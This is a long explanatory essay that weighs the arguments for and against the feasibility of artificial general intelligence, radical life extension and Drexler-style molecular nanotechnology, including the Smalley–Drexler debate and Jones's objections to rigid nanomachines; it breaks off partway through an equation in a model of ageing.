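# Whether artificial general intelligence, radical life extension and molecular nanotechnology can be achieved

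## The three goals and what it means to call them achievable

Transhumanists believe that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Much of their hope rests on three technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across all kinds of mental tasks. Radical life extension means making human lives far longer than today's by slowing ageing or repairing the damage it causes. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of large, complex objects by machines that guide each chemical reaction to a chosen place. Supporters and critics have argued for decades about whether people can achieve any of these, partly because people use "achieve" and the three names loosely.

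### Where the question came from

A longer life is the oldest of the three goals. In the Epic of Gilgamesh, from about 1700 BC, a king finds a herb that would make him immortal, but a snake steals it. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet gave the goal a modern form by asking whether medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit, though he assumed that nobody would become immortal.

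The other two goals date from the twentieth century. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as thinking if an interviewer could not tell its typed answers from a person's. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The physicist Richard Feynman anticipated nanotechnology in a 1959 talk. Eric Drexler turned the idea into a research programme in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described molecular assemblers, machines that would build structures by mechanically positioning reacting molecules. *Nanosystems* (1992), also by Drexler, provided the technical analysis.

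The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but an organised movement formed only around 1990. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998 and later wrote a history of transhumanist thought. He names superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human one), molecular nanotechnology and the copying of minds onto computers as developments that could each transform the human condition. He thinks even a small chance of one of them arriving soon deserves serious attention. But he also holds that transhumanism does not depend on their feasibility, since embryo screening, prosthetics and drugs for memory or mood already exist or are within reach. That may well be true of the movement, but it does not change the odds of achieving the three large goals.

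### Weak and strong versions

Each name covers a range of aims, and evidence for the modest end often turns up in arguments for the extreme one.

| Goal | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | Human-level performance on many mental tasks | Human-level performance on all of them, including unfamiliar ones |
| Radical life extension | A modest slowing of ageing that adds some healthy years | Indefinite life, in which nobody dies of old age |
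| Molecular nanotechnology | Placing single atoms or molecules at chosen spots | A desktop factory that builds large objects reaction by reaction |

For AGI, the difficult words are "whole range". A participant in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, set the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. A system could meet that threshold and still fail at the remaining 10%, or at tasks no employer pays for. Some people think AGI has already arrived, and whether they are right depends a good deal on the threshold used.

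AGI also differs from the singularity, an upheaval that many transhumanists expect to follow from it. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More separated several meanings of the word, including a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully forecast and a runaway growth of machine intelligence that leaves humans behind. More himself expected a gentler change, a fast but continuous surge into a new kind of life. A machine could match people at every mental task without bringing about any of these. In June 2002 a contributor to the mailing list SL4 complained, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, that Kurzweil was describing only the ordinary progress of technology. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near*.

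*The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by Humanity+ (the later name of Bostrom and Pearce's association), presents the strong version of life extension, in which future beings are free of disease, ageing and inevitable death. Even this falls short of immortality. If ageing stopped and a person faced the same small risk of death *p* every year, average remaining life would be about 1/*p* years. A yearly risk of one in a thousand gives an average of a thousand years, though accidents and infections would kill nearly two thirds of people before then. Longevity escape velocity is an intermediate version, the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Reaching it would require only partial repairs that arrive fast enough, not a complete cure for ageing, so whether it is achievable depends on the speed of research as much as on biology.

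The versions of nanotechnology differ in scale. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single device that placed a million atoms every second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram. A desktop factory would therefore need enormous numbers of these devices working in parallel, which is why some designs have assemblers build copies of themselves. The difference between the versions is even easier to miss because the word "nanotechnology" also covers other work. Worldwide funding for research under that name had reached billions of dollars by 2005, but little of it went to anything resembling Drexler's assemblers.

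Nobody can tell afterwards who was right about a goal unless someone specifies in advance which version of it is meant. Kurzweil graded 108 of his own predictions from a 1999 book and marked 89 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes scoring those predictions as difficult and contentious.

### Four questions in one word

A goal is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. It is technically feasible if engineers could build it by some sequence of steps that they could carry out. Calling it affordable adds that somebody would pay what those steps cost, and calling it reachable by a given date adds that all of this happens in time. Each claim is stronger than the one before, so the probabilities multiply:

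P(reached by the date) = P(possible) × P(feasible, if possible) × P(affordable, if feasible) × P(in time, if affordable)

Someone might put these at 95%, 80%, 70% and 30%, which multiply to about 16%. This person is nearly certain that physics allows the goal but doubts that it will be reached by the given date, and so could argue either side of a debate over whether it is "achievable".

It is easy to confuse whether a technology is possible with when it will arrive. *What is Transhumanism?*, a set of questions and answers from Humanity+ that transhumanists began drafting in 1998, gives a remark attributed to Wilbur Wright in 1901 as an example of someone declaring a thing technologically impossible. But the remark, that no one would master flight within a thousand years, is a forecast of a date. Humanity+ is more careful when it discusses timing itself. It notes that the moon landing came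 sooner than most people had expected, that fusion power remained out of reach after half a century of anticipation, and that the pace of any project depends on funding that nobody can foresee. We may therefore have good reason to think that a technology will come eventually but little idea when.

In some disputes over AGI, one side is arguing about feasibility and the other about economics. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one participant proposed a bet at a thousand to one on whether unemployment among college graduates, then 3%, would pass 20% by the end of 2027. Another objected that this was a different claim from the one about ability, and that many graduates would take other kinds of work anyway. Both could be right, because software able to do most desk jobs might cost too much, or firms might take years to reorganise around it. As a precedent, More pointed out that businesses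 had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became clear in the mid-1990s.

More disagrees with some advocates of life extension about when it will arrive, although this can sound like doubt about the goal. More thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before anyone built superintelligence, but was dismayed by how many advocates neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. Someone can believe that ageing is curable and still think it rash to risk their health by counting on a cure within forty years.

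On nanotechnology, Humanity+ argues that Drexler's designs are consistent with physical law and that no one has published a significant error in the calculations of *Nanosystems*. A sceptic may answer that decades of well-funded research have produced no assembler. Neither argument refutes the other, because the first concerns physical possibility and the second concerns feasibility, cost or date. The chemist Richard Smalley did dispute physical possibility, asserting that non-biological assemblers cannot exist. The lack of a published error is also weaker evidence than it seems, since few specialists may have looked for one.

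Some disagreements remain even after the questions are sorted. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and less as disputes about the technologies themselves. Kurzweil and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson are an example. Kurzweil plots one technology after another on a logarithmic scale and expects the trends to continue until they reach physical limits, with wars and depressions as brief interruptions. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson sees in the same history "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed. More data on chips would not settle their disagreement, but it is about pace and doesn't address whether the goals are physically possible.

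### Peaks behind cloud

In December 2009 the transhumanist periodical *h+ Magazine* ran an essay on Kurzweil and "Mount Improbable", the biologist Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a slow climb. Fight Aging!'s *A View of Technological Development* reproduces a long passage from it. The essay replaces the single mountain with a range covered by cloud, whose summits stand for cures for ageing, AGI and "productive nanosystems". The essayist writes, "We suspect such peaks exist, others claim they do not." Some of the many paths along the range may lead up in years or decades rather than centuries. Others are dead ends, which stand for wrong hypotheses about how to treat ageing or program intelligence.

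A goal may be impossible, or it may be possible even though every path tried so far has failed. This distinction matters for Humanity+'s argument that the more powerful technologies can be reached by several independent paths, so that if one is blocked, researchers can try another. If three paths each have an independent 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if the goal is impossible, all three fail together. A 40% chance that the goal is impossible caps the probability of success at 60%, however many paths people explore.

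The essay also cites a warning More gave in the exchange with Kurzweil. More considered a singularity likely but did "not see it as inevitable." It would take hard work, wisdom and luck, and war or a cultural revolt against change could stop it. More worried more deeply about how believing in inevitability affects people. In More's view, people are readily drawn to promises of salvation, and a singularity that others will bring about by a fixed date closely resembles one. More called those who wait for it "Passive Singularitarians".

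Kurzweil also disliked passivity but did not share the doubt. Kurzweil argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the underlying trends, and that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible". A short derivation supports this. If computing power *V* is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, then *V* = *aW*. If knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, then d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so both quantities grow exponentially as long as *a* and *b* stay constant. But the model predicts only computing power and has no term for intelligence or ageing. Kurzweil added a separate forecast that scientists would understand the brain well enough to recreate its powers by 2029. More had already questioned the inference from computing power to intelligence, and expected the singularity no earlier than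 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

Writers are still discussing the subject. More published the post "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts* in 2025. In *On Inevitability* (2026), Fernando Borretti argued that superintelligence is not inevitable and that the widespread belief that it is leads to much bad argument.

### Expecting, denying and suspending judgement

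Kurzweil represents the first of three attitudes that people take to these goals. Humanity+ shares this attitude but makes it conditional, saying that if civilisation continues to prosper, it is "almost inevitable" that humans will sooner or later have the option of becoming posthuman. This claim sets no date, so failure to reach that point by any particular year would not count against it.

Smalley flatly denies that assemblers can be built, but his denial covers only that goal. Other deniers reject the whole outlook, and they have had to adjust. The science writer John Horgan admits in *The Singularity Cult* that ChatGPT "caught me by surprise", and concludes that smirking at believers is no longer enough and that critics must scrutinise and expose them. Such a surprise should lead a denier to reconsider AI, but it is little evidence about whether chemists can build assemblers.

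The 2009 essayist suspects that the three goals are physically possible but suspends judgement on whether people can reach them. Bostrom similarly says that if nanotechnology is physically possible, it is very difficult to determine in advance how hard it will be to develop and how long that will take. Suspending judgement need not mean giving every goal even odds. A person can be confident that slowing ageing would break no law of physics, have no firm view on whether doctors could halt it, and doubt that they will do so by 2050.

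### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, rejects all three attitudes because each treats the aspirations as things that people might or might not achieve. *A Superlative Schema* (2007) compares them with the attributes of an infinite God, which theologians could never comfortably reconcile because a being able to do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. In a later reply to the transhumanist Michael Anissimov, Carrico argues that calls for "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" look like goals but guide no one's conduct in the laboratory, and that their real function is to signal membership of a subculture, much as a prayer does.

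A dilemma supports this point. Either transhumanists merely favour better medicine, software and manufacturing, in which case hardly anyone disagrees and the movement adds nothing, or they want something at odds with those practices as they exist, in which case they cannot claim the practices' scientific standing. Anissimov held that the goals are extremely challenging but seemingly inevitable if civilisation survives, and asked why people should not try. Carrico answered that trying consists of research, funding, regulation and teaching, and that declarations of faith draw people away from that work.

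Carrico's account may correctly explain why some people talk as they do, but it does not settle whether these technologies can exist. Whether a machine can build a working copy of itself does not depend on what its admirers get out of discussing it. Carrico also relied on the claim that no serious scientists or policy makers shared these preoccupations. That claim is now harder to defend for AI, since Horgan, a critic of the singularity, counts some of the world's richest and most powerful men among the believers in some version of it. Their money is evidence of conviction, though, which is what Carrico set out to explain.

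The dilemma is a bigger problem for the most modest form of the transhumanist case. When asked what happens if the project fails, Humanity+ replies that there is no single "it" on which everything depends. The group says people will still live healthier lives without immortality, and there may be stored organs for transplant even if bodies are not revived. On those terms almost any medical advance counts as success, which is the first horn of the dilemma. To avoid it, a transhumanist has to name a result that might not happen, such as a treatment that adds thirty years to the average life or an assembler that makes a second assembler from simple chemicals.

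## Arguments that physics and living things show the goals are possible

Supporters of transhumanism have three main arguments that definite results, such as an assembler that makes a second assembler, are possible. The first starts from the nature of physical law, the second from what living things already do, and the third from calculations about machines that nobody can yet build. Writing the arguments out as numbered premises makes their weak steps easier to find.

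### Whatever no law forbids

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) reproduces. Deutsch considers every conceivable change to physical objects. Laws of nature forbid some changes, such as sending a signal faster than light. Others happen by themselves, as when hydrogen collapses into stars. The rest happen only where the necessary knowledge is present, in genes or in brains: trees grow from air and water, and people turn raw materials into radio telescopes. Deutsch then argues that no change falls outside this list:

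1. If technology could never produce some change, whatever knowledge people applied, that failure would be a testable regularity in nature.
2. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
3. The explanation of this regularity would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
4. So the laws of nature forbid any change that technology could never produce.
5. So people could produce any change that the laws do not forbid, given the right knowledge.

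If this argument is sound, whatever is physically possible is also technically feasible. Anyone who agreed that no law of physics forbids a cure for ageing would have to agree that some sequence of steps leads to one.

The claim that every regularity has an explanation is an assumption, and philosophers of science have a standard counterexample. Presumably every solid gold sphere in the universe is less than a mile wide, but no law makes it so. Deutsch could reply that this is an accident, while a failure that persisted no matter what anyone knew would be too robust to be accidental. That seems right, but such a failure would be hard to test for, because people can observe that the knowledge they have tried does not work, but they cannot try all possible knowledge.

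The conclusion is even harder to apply, because it concerns the actual laws and all their consequences, including those nobody has worked out. In 1700 no one could have named the law that forbids a perpetual-motion machine, because physicists did not formulate thermodynamics until the nineteenth century. Deutsch also treats the available time and resources as part of the change. Halting ageing within a year at a given cost is therefore a different change from halting it at all, and the laws might allow it only with more time or money. The lack of a known law against a goal is good evidence that it is physically possible, but the argument requires more.

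The phrase "given the right knowledge" is also a major qualification. Someone with the key can read an encrypted file in a second. If the key is 100 digits long, a person who tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10⁸⁸ seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The right knowledge exists and is short, but blind search will not find it. Scientists do better than blind search when they can tell from partial successes that they are getting closer, but they can learn whether a particular goal offers such hints only by doing the research. Deutsch does not promise that people will find the knowledge. In a 2011 radio interview with KERA, he said further progress depends on people choosing to keep seeking it.

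In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, a bolder idea about what will happen and not only what could. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but Bostrom suggests that better instruments and general understanding will eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices, so it could still hold if Drexler's assemblers failed but some other method gave the same control over matter.

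Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out only the first possibility.

Development might also stop for good, through extinction or a permanent collapse. If the chance of that were 10% each century, and assemblers needed another twenty centuries of work, the chance of getting them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, even if the conjecture is true. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it gives no reason to expect any of the three goals this century rather than in the year 5000.

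### What living things demonstrate

An existence proof is an example, often from nature, which shows that a thing of a certain kind can exist. As an argument for one of the three goals it runs:

1. Nature contains something with a certain ability.
2. Whatever exists is physically possible.
3. The goal requires no ability beyond the one that the example has.
4. So the goal is physically possible.

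The first two premises are safe. The third is rarely true as it stands, and the distance between example and goal varies a lot.

For AGI, the example is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. It has exactly the ability required, because AGI means equalling people, not surpassing them. But it doesn't show that a machine built from other materials can do the same. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson points out that above a certain threshold every computing machine can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. He uses this to doubt that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, but it also applies to the brain. If the brain works by processes that a computer can calculate, then a computer with enough memory and time could reproduce what it does. A few critics, among them the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that the brain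 works this way. Even if it does, the simulation could be too slow to be useful.

For molecular nanotechnology, the usual example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A strand of RNA copied from a gene passes through it, and each group of three letters specifies one amino acid. A matching carrier molecule brings in that amino acid, the ribosome holds it against the end of the growing protein until the two bond, and the strand moves along by three letters. The ribosome shows that programmed machinery can position reactive molecules and join them in a chosen order. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, argues that ribosomes demonstrate each of the basic operations that an artificial system would need, though in a very different setting. Living things also show that such machinery can copy itself. Drexler's *Nanosystems*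 describes factories that could double their number in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and some bacteria double in 20 minutes.

The ribosome is a limited example because its products differ greatly from those Drexler proposes. It links about twenty kinds of amino acid with one kind of bond, making a flexible chain that folds largely through its own attractions and the jostling of the surrounding water. It also relies on random motion to bring the right carrier molecule. Drexler's later-stage factories would build diamond-like solids, in which each carbon atom bonds rigidly to several neighbours, and would work in a vacuum because their reactive tools would combine with water or air. A bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids per second, while *Nanosystems* describes devices that would perform more than a million operations per second, some 50,000 times as many. Enzymes,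 the proteins that hold molecules in position while they react, carry out a wider range of reactions, but no known enzyme builds diamond. The physicist Richard Jones, writing in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, considers it unclear how anyone would get from soft systems like those in biology to hard ones.

Supporters of life extension point to long-lived animals. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, which shows that a mammal's organs can keep working for two centuries. Radiocarbon in the eye lenses of Greenland sharks suggests that the largest are between about 270 and 510 years old. The naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent not much bigger than a mouse, can approach 40 years, about ten times a mouse's lifespan. Its yearly risk of death rises little, if at all, over most of that time, which suggests that a mammal's risk of dying need not climb steeply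 with age the way a human's does.

But these animals have genes that shape their bodies from conception. A treatment for people already alive would have to change a body that has already formed, with some 30 trillion cells, without disturbing what those cells are doing. Long-lived species are no evidence that this can be done. The shark is a particularly poor guide because it lives in near-freezing water, grows very slowly and may take more than a century to mature. None of the three animals lives indefinitely either. If human biology could match the bowhead's, people might reach 200, which would be radical life extension by most standards but far from the strong version of the goal.

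Reproduction provides an example closer to repair. A woman's egg cells form before she is born, so an egg can spend 35 years in an ageing body and still give rise to a baby with young tissue. But this happens when an embryo builds a new body from a single cell, and an adult who wants to stay alive needs to keep their existing body.

### Calculating before building

Drexler's own case for molecular nanotechnology does not depend on biology. He calls the method exploratory engineering, and Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes him describing its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law." Drexler developed it in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then in *Nanosystems*. The argument has this form:

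1. Established physics predicts how certain simple structures behave, within margins of error that engineers can estimate.
2. If a design uses only such structures, and its safety margins exceed those errors, it would perform at least as well as calculated.
3. A design of this kind performs a certain task at a certain level.
4. So the laws of nature permit that task at that level or better.

The conclusion is a lower bound, so better designs may be possible. It holds whether or not anyone knows how to build this one.

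Drexler's precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published the basic equation of rocketry in 1903. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Reaching orbit takes about 9.5 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen in oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start at about 8.7 times its final mass. That ratio is demanding but plausible, and people could calculate it decades before they had the pumps, alloys or guidance to build such a rocket. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957. Tsiolkovsky is a favourable example, though, because people remember early calculations mainly when the machines later worked.

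*Nanosystems* includes a design for a computer that works by moving rods instead of electric currents. Each rod is about a nanometre thick, slides in a channel and carries small knobs. Where two rods cross, a knob on one either blocks a knob on the other or lets it pass, depending on the first rod's position. "Blocked" and "free to move" serve as 0 and 1. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's figures for the design. A logic gate would occupy about 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres, the volume of a cube a little over 2 nanometres wide. It would switch in about 0.1 nanoseconds and lose less than 10⁻²¹ joules as heat, and the computer would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt.

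These figures are consistent. A rod that moves one nanometre in 0.1 nanoseconds averages 10 metres per second, less than a thousandth of the speed of sound in diamond, so it should waste little energy in vibration. The computer would use 10⁻¹⁶ joules per instruction, enough for 100,000 gates to switch. The heat loss per gate can be below the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, because a rod that slides back the way it came erases nothing. The computer would lose at least that minimum for each bit it erases when it clears its registers.

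Drexler chose rods because he could calculate their behaviour more confidently than that of electronic devices of the same size. An electronic computer might well be faster, so the rod computer gives only a lower bound on speed.

Heat also shakes the parts, so the design has to leave a margin. The typical energy of thermal motion, *kT*, is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The chance that a random push carries a part over an energy barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). Drexler's 2013 article gives 50 *kT* as a typical minimum for barriers against unwanted movements, or a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²² per push. A part that received ten trillion pushes per second would slip about once in 16 years, but in a computer with a billion such parts, one would slip every half second. Raising the barrier to 80 *kT* increases the time between slips for the whole computer to more than 170,000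 years. Exploratory engineering consists largely of giving up some performance in this way to make errors in the model harmless.

The method is convincing so long as the models cover everything that matters. Rintamaki, who wants to carry out the missing experiments, thinks the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if real devices turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. He is much more sceptical about scaling up from single devices to objects large enough to hold, despite the book's calculations for that stage. His doubt seems reasonable, because a margin that protects one part against a known kind of error does not protect a factory against errors missing from the model. Jones worries about surface forces and random motion, and Smalley worried about the chemistry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports little consensus on whether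 atomically precise manufacturing is feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it.

Drexler acknowledges that stiff, diamond-like parts are the easiest to model but probably among the hardest to make. Chemists can already make flexible, protein-like structures, but their folding is much harder to predict. The designs supported by the strongest calculations are therefore the furthest from what laboratories can make now. *Nanosystems* sketches a route, working backwards from diamond-building factories to simpler machines that assemble small molecular blocks in liquid, but in far less detail than it gives the finished machines. *Soft Machines* criticises Drexler's followers for treating that route as a secondary matter of engineering. The route is secondary to whether the machines are physically possible, but it is most of the question of whether they are technically feasible.

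The method also does not show when a technology will arrive. When Senator Al Gore asked at a hearing what advances to expect by 2010, Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how quickly a research programme would progress. The method is also hard to apply to ageing, because a doctor has to work with the patient's existing body and cannot choose parts simple enough to calculate, as an engineer can.

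### Possible but not near

Someone can accept all these arguments and still not expect to live to see any of the goals achieved. Aaronson took roughly this position in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He granted that Kurzweil's future was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humans survived long enough. But he was not convinced that it would arrive before 2045, "or even 2300", and guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

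Aaronson's main reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly and know exactly what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first. Aaronson thought there were many such questions to answer before "How can we stop death?" and "How can we build a human-level AI?", and that none had been answered. He also trusted the absence of counterarguments less for longer-range forecasts, because there was more time for someone to discover an unexpected reason why the goal was misconceived.

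The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. He argued that if nobody knows how to build AI, it will feel very hard, but that feeling is not evidence that it is far away. He added that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years away.

Developments in AI have supported Yudkowsky's point. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson admits that he should have taken more seriously the prospect of AI transforming civilisation within a decade. He had thought that saying "thousands of years, for all I know" expressed uncertainty, but concluded that in practice he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and none from those who predicted that things would stay the same. He notes in his defence that Yudkowsky had not foreseen that progress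 would come through ever larger neural networks. By September 2026, an OpenAI model had produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Aaronson then wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the singularity seemed to have started already but was "wildly unevenly distributed."

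## Arguments that the goals are impossible

An impossibility argument concludes that people can never reach a goal. The conclusion has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, so it isn't enough to show that the goal is hard or that today's methods fail. Critics have made such arguments against all three goals. Most of the disputes concern a single premise, usually about what the goal requires.

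### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He published his case against molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The article's subtitle, which Drexler later cited in full, asked how soon nanometre-scale robots would appear and answered "never". The argument runs:

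1. To make the intended reaction happen, an assembler must control every atom near the reaction site, including those it is not adding.
2. Each of these atoms needs its own manipulator, or "finger".
3. Fingers consist of atoms too, so there is no room for enough of them in a space about a nanometre across.
4. The atoms of a finger would bond to the atom it carries, so the finger could not always let go.
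5. So no assembler can build things by placing atoms one at a time.

Smalley called the lack of room the "fat fingers" problem and the unwanted bonding the "sticky fingers" problem. Both problems are real, because a nanometre is only about six carbon–carbon bonds long, and a tool that holds an atom firmly enough to carry it may well hold it too firmly to release.

Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting his proposal, which since 1981 had been to position reactive molecules, not to grip individual atoms. Drexler argued that enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together in the right position without such fingers, so an assembler would not need them either. He also cited Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

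The magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter in December 2003 with three others. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced them as a debate over whether assemblers are physically possible. In his first reply, Smalley apologised for any offence and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his own work in the field. He welcomed what he took to be Drexler's agreement that fingers could not work, and argued that larger building blocks would make control harder because each block has several atoms to control.

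Smalley then agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But he asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the assembler would select the right one and detect damage. Above all, he claimed that enzymes work only in water, and that no water-based chemistry makes crystals of silicon, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Smalley concluded that Drexler had to choose between an assembler limited to roughly what living things make and a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries."

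The claim that enzymes work only in water was too strong, since chemists had found in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents containing only traces of it. But these enzymes do not build silicon or steel either, so the challenge remained unanswered.

Drexler answered that the proposed factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would carry small molecules to positioning devices, which would press them together at chosen sites. Keeping the molecules apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or choose something else to build. Smalley saw this as a retreat from the earlier appeal to enzymes. It was not really a retreat, because Drexler had cited enzymes as evidence that molecules can be positioned without fingers, not as parts of the factories.

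The reacting molecules would vibrate more than a trillion times per second, so they would meet about a million times during each operation, even at a million operations per second. If each meeting had only a one in 10,000 chance of starting the intended reaction, it would still almost certainly happen. But an unwanted reaction would also have about a million chances to start during each operation.

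In his last letter, Smalley granted that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but he thought it would seldom be the right one. Many atoms have to move in a particular way as bonds break and form, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide them all. Smalley thought that guiding them required a large surrounding structure much like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably without one.

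Chemists can state what a reaction needs to get onto that list. If an unwanted reaction has to cross an energy barrier higher by Δ*E* than the intended one, it happens roughly e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*) times as often, where *kT* is again the typical thermal energy. Keeping errors to one in a trillion at room temperature requires a Δ*E* of about 28 *kT*, or a fifth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Some reactions will meet this standard, but the dispute is over whether enough of them do to build a working assembler, and neither letter-writer said how many do.

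By the end of the exchange, Smalley's position was weaker than the "never" of 2001. A short list of workable reactions might be enough, since an assembler could in principle build a great deal by repeating a few of them many times. Smalley also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow. He closed by accusing Drexler and "people around you" of scaring children with stories of self-replicating robots. Experiments, unlike the letters, can add reactions to the list or remove them, and by 2026 they had progressed to placing carbon.

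### Jones's objection to rigid machines

Richard Jones argues that stiff, diamond-like machines are a poor design at the nanometre scale, where heat, stickiness and surfaces matter far more than they do for visible machines. He does not claim that chemistry forbids assemblers, and his criticism is separate from Smalley's and in some ways harder to answer. In 2005 he listed six challenges for Drexler's programme, including the stability of small diamond-like parts, thermal shaking, friction, and the difficulty of letting raw materials into a factory while keeping water and air out.

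Heat limits how precisely a machine can position a part. A part held with stiffness *s* shakes by about √(*kT*/*s*). At room temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond, so it cannot reliably target one atom rather than its neighbour. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the shaking falls to 0.02 nanometres. Drexler's machines therefore have to be stiff all the way from the tip of the tool to its supporting frame.

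Surfaces cause trouble for tiny machines because small objects have so much surface relative to their volume. In a cube of diamond 2 nanometres wide, well over a third of the atoms lie within 0.15 nanometres of the outside, compared with about one in ten million in a cube a centimetre wide. Carbon atoms at a bare surface have unused bonds and tend to rearrange themselves, so a tiny gear may not keep its designed shape. Surfaces also attract each other at short range, so parts that touch may stick.

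Living cells use the same effects. The ribosome uses random motion, proteins stick together in the right arrangement because their surfaces match, and many molecular motors work by changing shape as water molecules jostle them. Jones concludes that engineers would do better to copy this approach than to shrink the gears and bearings of a conventional factory.

Drexler's side can answer some of these points. Capping a diamond surface with hydrogen uses up the spare bonds, and petroleum contains small hydrogen-capped cages of diamond-like carbon that are very stable. Designers can calculate the effects of heat and allow for them, as *Nanosystems* does. Cells are poor evidence about the best possible design because evolution can only modify what already works. Birds, for example, never evolved propellers. Jones can reply that evolution has worked at this scale for billions of years, whereas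 nobody has built one of Drexler's factories.

The disagreement is over whether cells use soft machines because they work best or because evolution could not reach anything else. If Jones is right, Drexler's designs may be slow, fragile or extremely expensive, but they could still work. His objection makes it less likely that molecular nanotechnology is technically feasible and affordable, but has little bearing on whether it is physically possible.

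### Sluggish cells or cancer

*Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* (Nelson and Masel, 2017) argues that multicellular animals and plants would age even if natural selection were perfect. Most other theories of ageing blame imperfect selection, which weakens after an animal starts to reproduce and so fails to remove genes that do harm late in life. If those theories are right, medicine might be able to correct the harm these genes do.

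Their model gives each cell two traits. Vigour, *v*, is how well the cell functions, and cooperation, *c*, is how much it does for the body at its own expense. A cell that loses vigour becomes sluggish, and one that loses cooperation tends towards cancer. Random damage lowers both traits, though a single mutation usually affects only one. Meanwhile a fraction α of the cells compete, so that those better at growing or surviving replace the rest. For a body of constant size, the average traits change at each step by roughly

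Δ*v* = α × cov(*v*, *f*)/*F* − *d*ᵥ

Δ*c* = α × cov(*c*, *f*)/*F* − *d*꜀

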